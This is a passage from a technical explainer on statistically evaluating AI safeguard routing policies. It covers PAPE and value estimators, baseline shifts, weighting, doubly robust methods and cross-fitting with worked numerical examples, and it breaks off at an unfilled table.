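The sample variance in each group estimates the corresponding term without bias. The 850 guarded requests that f doesn't flag and the 150 unguarded requests that it flags must count as zeros in this calculation. A is 1 for 12.5% of guarded requests and B is 1 for 80% of unguarded ones, so the variance is (0.125 × 0.875)/1,000 + (0.80 × 0.20)/1,000 = 0.000269. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0164, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.893 to 0.957.

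### The PAPE estimator

The estimator of the PAPE subtracts an estimate of what the lottery would achieve:

PAPÊ(f) = n/(n − 1) × [v̂(f) − p̂Ȳ₁ − (1 − p̂)Ȳ₀]

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that the policy flags, and Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the guarded and unguarded groups. In the example, the bracketed term is 0.925 − 0.15 × 0.825 − 0.85 × 0.885 = 0.049.

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects a small bias that comes from using the same requests to estimate both the flagged share and the average outcomes. The average of p̂Ȳ₁ is p_f E[Y(1)] plus Cov(f(X), Y(1))/n, and the average of (1 − p̂)Ȳ₀ is (1 − p_f)E[Y(0)] minus Cov(f(X), Y(0))/n. The extra terms sum to Cov(f(X), Y(1) − Y(0))/n, which is the PAPE divided by n. The bracket therefore equals (n − 1)/n times the PAPE on average, and multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias. With 2,000 requests, the correction changes the estimate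 by 0.00002.

The variance has three parts:

V(PAPÊ) = n²/(n − 1)² × [S̃₁²/n₁ + S̃₀²/n₀ + R]

R = (1/n²) × [PAPE² − n p_f(1 − p_f)τ² + 2(n − 1)(2p_f − 1) × PAPE × τ]

S̃₁² and S̃₀² are the expected sample variances of (f(X) − p̂)Y(1) and (f(X) − p̂)Y(0), the weighted outcomes with and without the safeguard. In this example, the weight f(X) − p̂ is +0.85 for flagged requests and −0.15 for the others. The average effect in the population, τ, is −0.06 here.

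R arises because every request's weight contains the same estimated share p̂, so the weighted outcomes are slightly correlated. Li and Imai find that R usually lowers the variance when a policy flags about half of all units. In the example it raises the variance, but only by about 1%. The three parts of the variance are 0.000106, 0.000077 and 0.000002, which give a standard error of 0.0136. To estimate the variance from data, Imai and Li replace each unknown quantity with its sample counterpart. Li and Imai maintain evalITR, a free package for the R programming language that computes the value, the PAPE and the versions with a cap.

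### Subtracting a constant first

Adding a constant to every outcome can change the standard error of these estimators. If a provider scored good outcomes as 2 and bad ones as 1, instead of 1 and 0, the standard error of the value would rise from 0.0164 to 0.0313, even though nothing of substance would change. Neyman's difference in means is unaffected, because a constant added to both groups cancels.

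The cause is the number of matching requests, which depends on the draw. Define

M = (1/n₁) Σ Tᵢf(Xᵢ) + (1/n₀) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − f(Xᵢ))

M is what the value estimator would give if every outcome were 1. It averages exactly 1 but varies slightly between experiments. In the example, 300 of the 2,000 requests are flagged, and the number of these assigned to the guarded group typically differs from 150 by about eight. If 158 are assigned to it, the unguarded group has 858 unflagged requests, and M is 1.016. With the same success rates as before, the estimate would then be 0.939 instead of 0.925, only because the random assignment matched the policy for more requests.

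The remedy is to subtract a constant c from every outcome, compute the estimate and add c back. This gives v̂ − c(M − 1). Since M − 1 averages zero, the new estimate is unbiased for any c chosen in advance. Its variance is

V(v̂) − 2c Cov(v̂, M) + c² V(M)

which is smallest when c = Cov(v̂, M)/V(M). Write κ₁₁ for the average outcome of flagged requests with the safeguard and κ₀₀ for the average outcome of unflagged requests without it. Then

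V(M) = p_f(1 − p_f)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Cov(v̂, M) = p_f(1 − p_f)(κ₁₁/n₁ + κ₀₀/n₀)

and dividing the second by the first gives

c* = (n₀/n)κ₁₁ + (n₁/n)κ₀₀

This is Proposition 1 of Li and Imai, who write the constant as one to add rather than subtract. In the example, κ₁₁ is 125/150 = 0.833 and κ₀₀ is 800/850 = 0.941. The groups are the same size, so the best constant is halfway between them, at 0.887. Subtracting it lowers the variance from 0.000269 to 0.000069 and the standard error from 0.0164 to 0.0083. Without the subtraction, the provider would need almost four times as many requests for the same precision. With 158 flagged requests in the guarded group, the corrected estimate is again 0.925.

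The constant doesn't have to be exact. A guess of 0.80 gives a standard error of 0.0084. Counting failures instead of successes (scoring a bad outcome as −1 and a good one as 0) is equivalent to subtracting 1 and gives 0.0085. The estimate stays unbiased if the provider takes the constant from earlier traffic, while calculating it from the experiment itself adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. In Li and Imai's simulations with 100 units per experiment, the standard error was lowest at the shift their formula predicts.

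The best constant depends on the quantity being estimated. For the gain over never guarding, it is 0.70 here, halfway between the success rates of flagged requests with and without the safeguard. Using it reduces the standard error from 0.0137 to 0.0079, so the gain of 0.040 is about five standard errors above zero instead of about three.

Proposition 1 also states that the best constant for the PAPE is the same as for the value, apart from a difference that vanishes in large samples. This doesn't agree with the variance formula for the PAPE given above. Only S̃₁² and S̃₀² in that formula depend on the constant, and choosing the constant to minimize the variance gives 0.727 in the example instead of 0.887. The practical difference is small. Subtracting 0.887 cuts the standard error of the PAPE from 0.0136 to 0.0075, and subtracting 0.727 cuts it to 0.0071.

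### When the data set the threshold

So far the threshold has been fixed. Under a cap, such as "flag at most 15% of requests", the provider may not know which score cuts off the top 15% of traffic, so Imai and Li use the score that cuts off the top 15% of the sample. The flagged share is then known in advance, so the PAPE estimator doesn't need the n/(n − 1) factor. However, the estimator is slightly biased because the threshold is estimated from the sample.

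The size of this bias depends on the requests between the estimated threshold and the true one. The error is their share of traffic times the safeguard's average effect on them. Imai and Li show that, if no two requests have the same score, the share of the population below the estimated threshold follows a beta distribution regardless of how the scores are distributed. They use this to bound the probability that the error exceeds any given size. The bound also requires a limit on how large the average effect can be near the threshold, which they estimate by assuming that the effect changes smoothly with the score.

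With 2,000 requests and a 15% cap, the sample threshold typically flags between 14.2% and 15.8% of the population. If the safeguard changes outcomes by 0.2 on average near the threshold, an error of 0.8 percentage points shifts the result by 0.0016, a fifth of the standard error after centering. Errors in the two directions mostly cancel over repeated experiments, leaving an average bias of about 0.0001. A provider can avoid this bias by setting the threshold on earlier traffic and accepting that the flagged share will not be exactly 15%.

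To compare two capped policies, the PAPD estimator uses only the requests on which they disagree, but its variance depends on how often both would flag the same request if the thresholds were estimated again from new samples. One experiment gives only one pair of thresholds, so Imai and Li assume the worst case, in which the two policies rank requests identically. Their intervals therefore tend to be a little too wide.

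### How well the intervals perform

The variance formulas hold at any sample size, but a 95% interval also assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. Imai and Li tested this by simulation. They drew samples of 100, 500 and 2,000 from a dataset on infant health and generated outcomes with a formula from a 2017 data-analysis competition, so they could calculate the true values. The policies came from three algorithms trained beforehand and held fixed. For each setting, they ran 1,000 trials and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

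Coverage was between 93.2% and 98.0% across every estimator, sample size and effect size. For the PAPE without a cap, it stayed between 94.3% and 96.2%. The highest figures were all for comparisons of two policies, where the worst-case variance makes the intervals too wide. With 1,000 trials, chance would move a true rate of 95% by up to about 1.4 points either way, so it could explain most of the remaining variation. The average error was at most 0.008 with 100 units and 0.002 with 2,000.

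An experiment with 100 units can be too small to be useful even if its confidence intervals have good coverage. In the setting with small effects, the true PAPE was 0.066 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.124, so an interval with correct coverage would usually include values for both a useless policy and an excellent one. At 2,000 units, the standard deviation was 0.026. The simulations also used continuous outcomes with normally distributed noise. The normal approximation is much less reliable for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs only a few times in the whole experiment, as serious harm might.

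### Coin flips instead of fixed counts

On a live system, requests arrive one at a time and many servers handle them, so keeping n₁ fixed is awkward. Tossing a coin for each request is easier. If the coin has the same bias for every request, the provider can still use all the formulas above with the observed counts. This works because, given n₁, every set of n₁ requests is equally likely to be the guarded one, as under complete randomization.

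The other way to analyze coin flips is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each request a weight Wᵢ. The weight is zero if the coin disagreed with the policy. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the probability of the decision the coin made, so with a fair coin it is 2. The estimate is

v̂ = (1/n) Σ WᵢYᵢ

This estimator is less precise than Neyman's version unless a constant is subtracted. Among 2,000 requests, the number on which a fair coin agrees with the policy has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 22, and the standard error in the example is 0.0223 instead of 0.0164. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) derives the best constant for this estimator. With a fair coin, the formula reduces to the policy value itself, 0.925. Subtracting it gives a standard error of 0.0083, the same as with the best shift under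 fixed counts.

Another remedy, called self-normalization, is to divide the estimate by the average weight. Adding a constant to every outcome then raises the estimate by exactly that constant, so there is nothing to tune. Gupta and colleagues point out that the self-normalized estimate has a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

### Probabilities that differ by request

A provider may not want to use the same coin for everything. It might guard nearly all requests that look dangerous and hardly any that look ordinary. Imai and Li remark that their method extends easily to unequal probabilities, but they work out the formulas only for complete randomization. Inverse-probability weighting covers the general case. If e(X) is the probability that a request with content X gets the safeguard, the estimate becomes

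v̂ = (1/n) Σ [Tᵢf(Xᵢ)Yᵢ/e(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − f(Xᵢ))Yᵢ/(1 − e(Xᵢ))]

A flagged request appears in the first term with probability e(X) and is weighted by 1/e(X), so on average it contributes Y(1). Similarly, an unflagged request contributes Y(0) on average. This only works if every decision the policy would make had some chance of happening in the experiment. For example, an experiment that always guards a certain kind of request can't evaluate a policy that would leave those requests unguarded.

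The plain formula would be badly wrong here. Suppose the provider guards 90% of the requests that f flags and 10% of the rest, again with 2,000 requests, so that about 440 are guarded and 1,560 are not. The matching requests include 225 good outcomes among the guarded and 1,440 among the unguarded. The plain formula gives 225/440 + 1,440/1,560 = 1.43, which is impossible because no outcome can exceed 1. Weighting gives (225/0.9 + 1,440/0.9)/2,000 = 0.925.

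Unequal probabilities also change which policies the experiment measures well. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021), a paper on experiments that adjust as data come in, attributes the variance largely to how closely the assignment probabilities match the policy being evaluated. In the example, with each policy's own value subtracted first, moving from a fair coin to the 90/10 scheme lowers the standard error for f from 0.0083 to 0.0062. For never guarding, it rises from 0.0101 to 0.0170, because only a tenth of the flagged requests go unguarded and each counts ten times. The same paper also proves that a doubly robust estimator of the kind described below stays unbiased when the probabilities depend on earlier results, provided the experimenter knows them.

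The method depends on the system correctly recording the probability it used for each decision, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call "perfect logging" in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. If a fault made the policy's preferred decision 10% less likely than recorded, the weighted estimate would average 0.833 instead of 0.925. Analysts sometimes limit very large weights by treating small probabilities as if they were larger, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

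### Adding a model of outcomes

Subtracting a constant works because it removes the predictable part of each outcome, and a model can predict better than a constant. Let m(x, t) be a prediction of the outcome for a request with content x under decision t. The simplest way to use m, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, is to average its predictions for the policy's decisions and ignore the experiment. The estimate then includes any error in the model's predictions.

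A doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the experiment to correct them:

v̂ = (1/n) Σ [m(Xᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + Wᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Tᵢ))]

The weights are the same as before. If the model predicts 0.05 too high for every request, the second part averages −0.05 and cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased when the probabilities are correct, however bad the model is. It is also unbiased when the model is right and the probabilities are wrong, which is why it is called doubly robust. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. With the logging fault above and a model that predicts 0.05 too high, the bias is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, compared with 0.093 for plain weighting.

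In a properly logged experiment the provider already knows the probabilities, so this second protection is mostly a safety net. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) sets it aside and studies the method only for its lower variance. Dudík and colleagues show where the reduction comes from. With known probabilities, the variance of the doubly robust estimator is

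(1/n) × {Var[μ(X)] + E[σ²(X)/q(X)] + E[(1 − q(X))/q(X) × Δ(X)²]}

All four quantities refer to the decision the policy would make. μ(X) is the true average outcome for requests with content X, σ²(X) is the variance of outcomes among those requests, q(X) is the probability that the experiment makes the policy's decision, and Δ(X) is the model's error. Plain weighting has the same formula with μ(X) in place of Δ(X), so the model helps by replacing the squared average outcome with its own squared error.

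The following table applies this to policy f with 2,000 requests and a fair coin. The last model uses the true success rate for each of the three kinds of request, with and without the safeguard.

| Prediction | Var[μ] | Noise term | Model-error term | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain weighting) | 0.003 | 0.133 | 0.859 | 0.0223 |
| Constant 0.925 | 0.003 | 0.133 | 0.003 | 0.0083 |
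| Exact rate for each kind | 0.003 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.0082 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the constant. Even an exact model of the three kinds adds almost nothing, because most of the remaining variation is chance differences between requests of the same kind. To do much better, a model would have to predict which individual ordinary requests will go badly. If it could do that perfectly, the standard error would fall to 0.0059, the same as if the provider had deployed the policy on all 2,000 requests and averaged the outcomes. A good model may help more on real traffic, which is more varied than three kinds of request.

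Experiments on real data gave similarly mixed results. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets, in which the right answer is known for every item, and for each item hid the result of every choice except one picked at random. They then compared each estimate with the true value, repeating this 500 times per dataset. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors. The direct method was much more biased because its linear model fitted poorly.

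Gupta and colleagues point out that a model doesn't always reduce the variance. In their simulations, the best constant had lower error than a doubly robust estimator with a fitted model. On logs from the online fashion store ZOZOTOWN, the average relative error was 12.8% for plain weighting, 11.4% for the doubly robust estimator, 11.1% for self-normalization and 10.8% for the best constant. The errors of the last three methods varied by nearly four percentage points between runs, so their order is uncertain.

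A doubly robust estimator requires more decisions than Neyman's. Someone has to choose the model, its inputs and how to fit it, and could try several versions until the policy they favor looks good. Its confidence intervals usually rely on large samples, but so does calculating a 95% interval from Neyman's exact variance. Dudík and colleagues also give an error bound that holds at any sample size, but they expect it to be too loose in most settings. With the exact model in the table, the bound is ±0.032, about twice the usual ±0.016. Neyman's estimator with a constant fixed in advance is probably the better choice for a first evaluation, and a model is worth adding when the provider has features that predict individual outcomes well.

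The model must also be fitted on separate data. If it is fitted to the same outcomes it is supposed to predict, its errors on them will look too small, and the correction will no longer cancel its bias. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* also requires that the policy not depend on the requests used to evaluate it, whether or not the estimator includes a model.

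## Training bias and how cross-fitting removes it

A provider that has run a randomized experiment to evaluate a policy will usually want to train a better router on the same 2,000 requests, because they also contain information about where the safeguard helps. But the value estimator is unbiased only if the policy doesn't depend on the requests used to evaluate it. A router's score on its own training data tends to be too high, often by a lot.

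### A router that learns from noise

Suppose a safeguard has no effect. The experiment covers 100 categories with 20 requests each, and the provider guards ten randomly chosen requests in each category. Outcomes have the same average in every category and a standard deviation of 0.3. The learning procedure estimates the effect in each category by the difference in means between guarded and unguarded requests, and guards the category if the estimate is positive.

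These estimates are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.134, and about half of them are positive. On the training data, the router's gain over never guarding is the average of all the estimates after the negative ones are set to zero. For normally distributed noise, this average is 0.399 times the standard deviation, so the router appears to gain 0.399 × 0.134 = 0.054 per request even though its true gain is zero.

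The standard error does not reveal the training bias. With a suitable constant subtracted, the formula for a fixed policy gives a standard error of about 0.0095, so the gain appears to be more than five standard errors above zero. That formula assumes a policy chosen beforehand, but here the same chance differences determined both the policy and its score.

The bias grows as the router divides traffic more finely. The table keeps the 2,000 requests and changes only the number of categories.

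| Categories | Requests in each | Apparent gain | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 guarded, 100 not | 0.017 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 guarded, 10 not | 0.054 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 guarded, 1 not | 0.169 | 0 |

A fine-tuned language model can distinguish far more than 1,000 kinds of request, so it may fit the noise even more closely.

The bias can also make a harmful safeguard look beneficial. If the safeguard lowers outcomes by 0.06 in each of the 100 categories, its estimated effect is still positive by chance in about a third of them. A router that applies the safeguard in those categories appears to raise outcomes by 0.029 per request on its training data but actually lowers them by 0.020.

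### Sample splitting

The simplest remedy is to divide the requests at random, train the router on one part and evaluate it on the other. In the example with no effect, a router trained on the first part still guards about half of the categories. But the noise in the second part is unrelated to which categories the router guards, so the estimated gain averages zero. As Imai and Li point out, the methods for a fixed policy then apply unchanged.

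Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, names three drawbacks of a single split: it uses only part of the data for training, it uses only part for testing, and different random splits can give widely different estimates.

To illustrate the first two drawbacks, suppose the safeguard raises outcomes by 0.10 in half of the categories and lowers them by 0.10 in the rest. A perfect router would gain 0.050 per request compared with never using the safeguard. Trained on all 2,000 requests, the simple procedure makes the right decision for about 77% of categories and gains 0.027. Trained on 1,000, it is right for about 70% and gains 0.020. Testing on 1,000 requests instead of 2,000 also raises the standard error from about 0.0095 to about 0.013.

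### The cross-fitting procedure

Cross-fitting recovers most of what a single split wastes. Each request helps to train some routers and to test another, but never both for the same router. The version that Imai and Li set out works as follows:

1. Specify the whole learning procedure, F, which takes in a set of randomized requests with their outcomes and returns a router, including its threshold.
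2. Divide the n requests at random into K folds of equal size, with the same number of guarded requests in each.
3. Set the first fold aside and run F on the other K − 1 folds.
4. Apply the resulting router to the requests in the first fold and record which ones it flags. Estimate its value from that fold alone, using the fold's own counts of guarded and unguarded requests.
5. Do the same for every other fold, training a new router each time.
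6. Average the K estimates.

With 2,000 requests and K = 5, the provider trains each router on 1,600 requests and tests it on the remaining 400. The full procedure uses each request four times for training and once for testing.

The router tested on each fold depends only on the other folds, not on the test fold's outcomes or random assignments. Conditional on the other folds, the router is a fixed policy, so the proof for fixed policies applies. The estimate from each fold is therefore unbiased for the value of the router tested there.

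The K estimates are dependent because requests that test one router also train the others. This dependence complicates the variance of their average but doesn't bias it, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

The next table compares the methods in the example where the safeguard helps in half of the categories, assuming that every fold gets an equal share of each category.

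| Method | Training requests per router | Requests tested | True gain, on average | Estimated gain, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on the training data | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| One split in half | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Cross-fitting, K = 5 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cross-fitting, K = 10 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

When tested on its training data, a router that is right about three-quarters of the time scores higher than a perfect router could. Cross-fitting gives correct scores for the routers it trains, and these routers are almost as good as one trained on all the data.

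More folds bring the training size closer to n but require more training runs. The extra runs are practical for a small classifier on top of existing scores, but may not be for a large neural network. The result also depends somewhat on how the requests are randomly assigned to folds. Fava addresses this by repeating the procedure with new random folds and averaging the results.

### The average router and the deployed router

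After cross-fitting, a provider has K routers and one estimate. The provider usually then runs F once more on all n requests and deploys the resulting router, which was not tested during cross-fitting.

Li and Imai define what the estimate refers to. Imagine drawing many training sets of size n(K − 1)/K from the population and training a router on each. Let f̄(x) be the share of these routers that would flag a request with content x. The cross-fitted estimate is unbiased for

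E[f̄(X)Y(1) + (1 − f̄(X))Y(0)]

which is the average value of the routers that F produces from that much data. The corresponding PAPE is the covariance between f̄(X) and the effect of the safeguard.

The deployed router differs from this average in two ways. It was trained on more data, which usually increases the gain slightly (0.027 instead of 0.025 in the example). It is also a single router, which may be better or worse than others trained on the same amount of data. In the example, the true gains of routers trained on all 2,000 requests have a standard deviation of about 0.004, less than half the standard error of the estimate, so the distinction matters little there.

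The difference between the average gain and the gain of a particular router matters much more when training is unstable. Suppose nine in ten training sets produce a router that gains 0.040, while the tenth produces one that flags far too much and loses 0.060. The average gain is 0.030, but no router the provider could deploy has that gain. All five routers in a cross-fitting run might be good while the sixth, trained on all the data, is bad.

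A high cross-fitted estimate may also be weak evidence about the particular router. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves a related result for cross-validation, which applies the same procedure to prediction error. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent, given the input features, of the true error of the model fitted to all the data. In that case, a good result is no evidence that this model is better than others from the same procedure. The paper did not study routing policies, and the dependence may be stronger for other kinds of model.

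Statisticians also differ about which average to target. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, target the expected performance over training sets of the given size, as Li and Imai do. Fava targets the average performance of the K models from the actual run. The same estimate is unbiased for both, but its margin of error can depend on the target.

Fava's choice suggests that the provider could also keep all K routers and pick one at random for each request. The value of this combined policy is exactly the average of the K routers' values, which is what cross-fitting tested. However, a user who repeats a request may get a different decision. Fava shows that averaging the models' numerical predictions is at least as accurate as picking one model at random. This guarantee doesn't extend to a majority vote among routers, which does worse than a random pick on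 any kind of request where most of the routers are wrong.

### When a separate test set is better

Evaluating a learning procedure is statistically harder than evaluating one router. Luo and Barber (2024) proved this for prediction algorithms in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. They considered tests that can run an algorithm any number of times but use no knowledge of how it works, and that keep the false positive rate below a set level for every algorithm and population. Such tests have little power unless the available dataset is many times larger than the training set size of interest.

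In their example, the task is to predict a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time, and the test checks whether an algorithm does better than guessing. If the false-positive rate is 5% and the dataset has only one more point than the training size, no test can detect even a flawless algorithm more than about 10% of the time. By their formula, the limit is about 12% when the training size is 80% of the data, as in five-fold cross-fitting. An 80% chance of detection requires at least four times as much data as the training size for a flawless algorithm, and about 15 times as much for one that is wrong 40% of the time.

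An algorithm can do well on nearly all training sets but fail badly on those with some rare feature. The K training sets in a cross-fitting run overlap heavily and come from a single dataset, so all of them may lack that feature. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that changing one data point barely affects its performance, rarely helps. Luo and Barber found that it helps only if the stability is so strong that all the fitted models perform almost identically, in which case testing one of them would be enough.

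Their theorems concern prediction error, though the argument seems to carry over to policy values. The theorems are consistent with cross-fitting being unbiased, because an estimate can be right on average over many datasets even if we can't tell, without further assumptions, how far off it is in the one we have.

Testing a single fitted model avoids the problem, because its performance on new requests is just an average over those requests. A separate test set is therefore the better choice when a provider has to decide whether to launch one particular router, especially if a bad one could do serious damage. It is also better when requests are plentiful or when training is too expensive to repeat. The provider then has to deploy the router it tested, because retraining on all the data would probably improve the router slightly but would produce one that nobody has tested.

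Cross-fitting is more useful when randomized requests are scarce, or when a provider is choosing between two learning procedures. It also suits providers that retrain often, because the average over many routers then reflects what users will experience over time. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's first biology classifier within two months of launch.

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, offer a compromise that uses all the data and still evaluates the final policy. They divide the data into batches and start from a baseline policy, such as never guarding. They train a policy on the first batch and use all the later batches to estimate its improvement over the baseline. Then they train on the first two batches, use the remaining batches to estimate the improvement over the previous policy, and so on. The sum of these estimated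 improvements estimates the final policy's gain over the baseline.

No data remain to test the last update, so the method leaves it out. This works if the policy has almost stopped changing by then. The theory holds only for large samples. In simulations with 77 ways of generating data, the standard errors were over 40% smaller than with sample splitting, and the learned policies were also better.

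### Leaks between training and testing

Cross-fitting removes only the training bias that comes from steps inside F. If a step outside F carries information from a test fold into the router, some of the bias remains.

Tuning is the most likely source of bias. Engineers might run cross-fitting with 20 different thresholds, prompts or hyperparameters (training settings, such as how long training runs) and report the best result. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest overstates the gain on average. In the example where the safeguard does nothing, if the 20 estimates were independent and each router flagged about half of the requests, the highest would show an apparent gain of about 0.018 on average. Similar settings give similar estimates, so the bias would usually be smaller in practice.

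The solution is to make tuning part of F. For each test fold, the provider chooses the settings using only the other K − 1 folds, perhaps with a second round of cross-fitting inside them. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings that each require retraining, choosing the settings takes 500 training runs, and training the routers for testing takes five more. Tuning a threshold takes fewer runs, because one trained classifier can serve for all the candidate thresholds. Setting a threshold to flag the top 15% of scores in the test fold is a much smaller problem than tuning on that fold's outcomes, because it uses only the scores.

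Cross-fitting is harder to apply to prompts that people write. If an engineer reads the failures from the whole experiment and then rewrites a classifier's instructions, those instructions reflect every fold. The engineer can't forget one fold at a time and rewrite them from the others. The practical solution is to finish the prompt first and then test it on new randomized requests.

The guard model underneath the router can be a leak too. Many routers add a small trained layer to a large classifier, and the provider may already have trained that classifier on the same logs. Retraining only the small layer in each fold leaves the test requests' influence on the classifier in place. The damage depends on what the earlier training used:

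- If it used outcomes from the experiment, the classifier may have learned which guarded requests happened to go well, and the estimate can be biased even for the requests in the experiment.
- If it used labels that don't depend on the random assignment, randomization still gives an unbiased estimate for those requests. But the classifier may fit them better than future traffic, so the estimate would be too high for the population.

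To prevent both, the provider can evaluate on requests that arrived after the classifier's training data ended, or retrain the classifier for each fold. Random splitting can also put closely related requests in different folds, so the provider may need to split by user, time or category instead.

### Cross-fitting in double machine learning

Cross-fitting works the same way here as in double machine learning, a method from economics for estimating quantities such as an average treatment effect, but it serves a different purpose. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for swapping the roles of two halves of the data and averaging the results, and extends the procedure to K folds.

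In double machine learning, the learned model estimates a nuisance function, an auxiliary quantity that the analyst needs to calculate something else, such as the expected outcome for each kind of unit. The model isn't meant to be deployed. Like the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate, it needs separate training data, which cross-fitting provides without leaving any data unused. The number of folds doesn't affect which quantity is being estimated. In router evaluation it does, because changing the number of folds changes the training size and therefore the routers whose average value is the target.

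The guarantees also differ. Li and Imai's unbiasedness result holds at any sample size and for any learning procedure. The theory of double machine learning is asymptotic (it describes what happens as the sample grows without limit), and it requires the nuisance estimates to improve fast enough. In a leading case with two nuisance estimates, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which must shrink faster than 1/√n. Errors that each shrink like n^(−0.3) are too slow alone, but their product shrinks like n^(−0.6), which is fast enough. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) warns that off-the-shelf algorithms may not meet such conditions.

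A safeguard evaluation can use both kinds of cross-fitting at once. For each fold, the provider trains a router and fits an outcome model on the other folds, then uses both to compute a doubly robust estimate on the held-out fold.

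## The uncertainty of a cross-fitted estimate

The five estimates from five-fold cross-fitting aren't independent, because each fold is used once as test data and four times as training data. The variance of their average therefore isn't necessarily a fifth of the variance of one estimate, as it would be if they were independent.

The shared data can make the estimates positively or negatively correlated. Any two of the five routers share three of their four training folds, so they tend to be good or bad together, which makes their estimates rise and fall together. The correlation can be negative if, for example, a safeguard does harm on average and the learning procedure guards everything when the safeguard looked beneficial in training and nothing otherwise. With two folds, if fold 1 happens to favor the safeguard, the estimate on fold 1 is never below zero, but the router trained on fold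 1 guards everything and usually scores below zero on fold 2. If the noise in each fold's estimated effect has a standard deviation equal to the average harm, the two estimates have a correlation of about −0.06.

### Nadeau and Bengio's lemma

Call the variance of a single fold's estimate V₁ and the covariance between two folds' estimates C. The folds are interchangeable before the data come in, so V₁ is the same for every fold and C is the same for every pair. The variance of the average is then

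V(v̂_K) = V₁/K + ((K − 1)/K) C

A provider can estimate most of V₁ from the outcomes within a fold. C is harder, because a run gives only one estimate per fold. Li and Imai get around this with a lemma from Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio's work on the prediction error of learning algorithms. Let S_F² be the sample variance of the K estimates, which is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by K − 1. This number also equals half the average squared difference between two folds' estimates. The expected squared difference between two estimates with the same mean is 2V₁ − 2C, so

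E(S_F²) = V₁ − C

Putting C = V₁ − E(S_F²) into the first formula gives

V(v̂_K) = V₁ − ((K − 1)/K) E(S_F²)

Although scatter between folds usually indicates noise, the formula subtracts it because V₁ already accounts for the noise in a single fold's estimate. If the fold estimates scatter as much as V₁ predicts, they are behaving as if they were independent, and averaging cancels most of the noise. If they scatter much less, they are moving together, and averaging cancels little of it.

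A common shortcut treats the K estimates as independent and uses S_F²/K as the variance. By the lemma, this is too small by exactly C on average. Imai and Li note that an earlier paper similarly applied a t-test to cross-validated results without giving a formal justification.

### The terms of Theorem 4

Li and Imai's Theorem 4 breaks V₁ into parts. Each fold has m = n/K requests, m₁ of them guarded and m₀ not. As before, A is f̂(X)Y(1), B is (1 − f̂(X))Y(0) and D is the effect Y(1) − Y(0), where f̂ is now a router trained on the other folds. The theorem states that

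V(v̂_K) = E(S_A²)/m₁ + E(S_B²)/m₀ + E[Cov(f̂(Xᵢ), f̂(Xⱼ) | Xᵢ, Xⱼ) DᵢDⱼ] − ((K − 1)/K) E(S_F²)

for two different requests i and j in the same fold.

S_A² and S_B² are the sample variances of A and B within a fold. Together, the first two terms are the variance of a fixed policy tested on m requests, averaged over the routers that training might produce. (The 2024 paper has a misprint in the definition behind these terms. The supplement to the 2019 paper has it right.)

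The third term is the training covariance. It arises because the same router classifies all the requests in a fold. A different training set might have produced a router that flags both request i and request j, or neither, so their contributions to the estimate are linked even though the requests are independent. The term equals the variance of the routers' true values, so it can't be negative, although Li and Imai describe it only as often positive. A router's value is E[Y(0)] + E[f̂(X)D]. Only the second part depends on the router, and its variance over training sets is the expression in the theorem.

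So V₁ has two sources, the noise in testing a router on m requests and the variation in which router training produces. Li and Imai typically found the training covariance to be relatively small in their numerical experiments. It is also small in the earlier example, where the safeguard helps in half of the 100 categories. Routers trained on 1,600 requests have true gains with a standard deviation of about 0.0043, so the training covariance is 0.000019, compared with about 0.00045 for the noise in testing on 400 requests. But the variance of the average is only about 0.00009, so a provider that left the training covariance out of V₁ would understate that variance by about a fifth.

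The training covariance can dominate when training is unstable. In the earlier case, where one training set in ten gives a router that scores 0.1 below the others, it is 0.1² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009. That is twice the variance from testing on 400 requests in the example with 100 categories.

The last term in the theorem is the correction from the lemma and accounts for the gain from averaging K folds. The variance of a cross-fitted PAPE has the same structure, but the expression for the training covariance is longer.

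### An example with five folds of 400 requests

If training always produces policy f from the invented population, the training covariance is zero and the folds are independent, so the correct standard error is known. With a suitable constant subtracted, the estimate from one fold of 400 requests has a variance of 0.000343. The average of five folds has a fifth of that variance, 0.0000686, so its standard error is 0.0083.

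A provider doesn't know that the folds are independent, so it has to use the scatter between them. The next table shows what the formula gives for three values of S_F² that could easily occur.

| Between-fold variance, S_F² | Variance by the formula | Standard error | Shortcut, √(S_F²/5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
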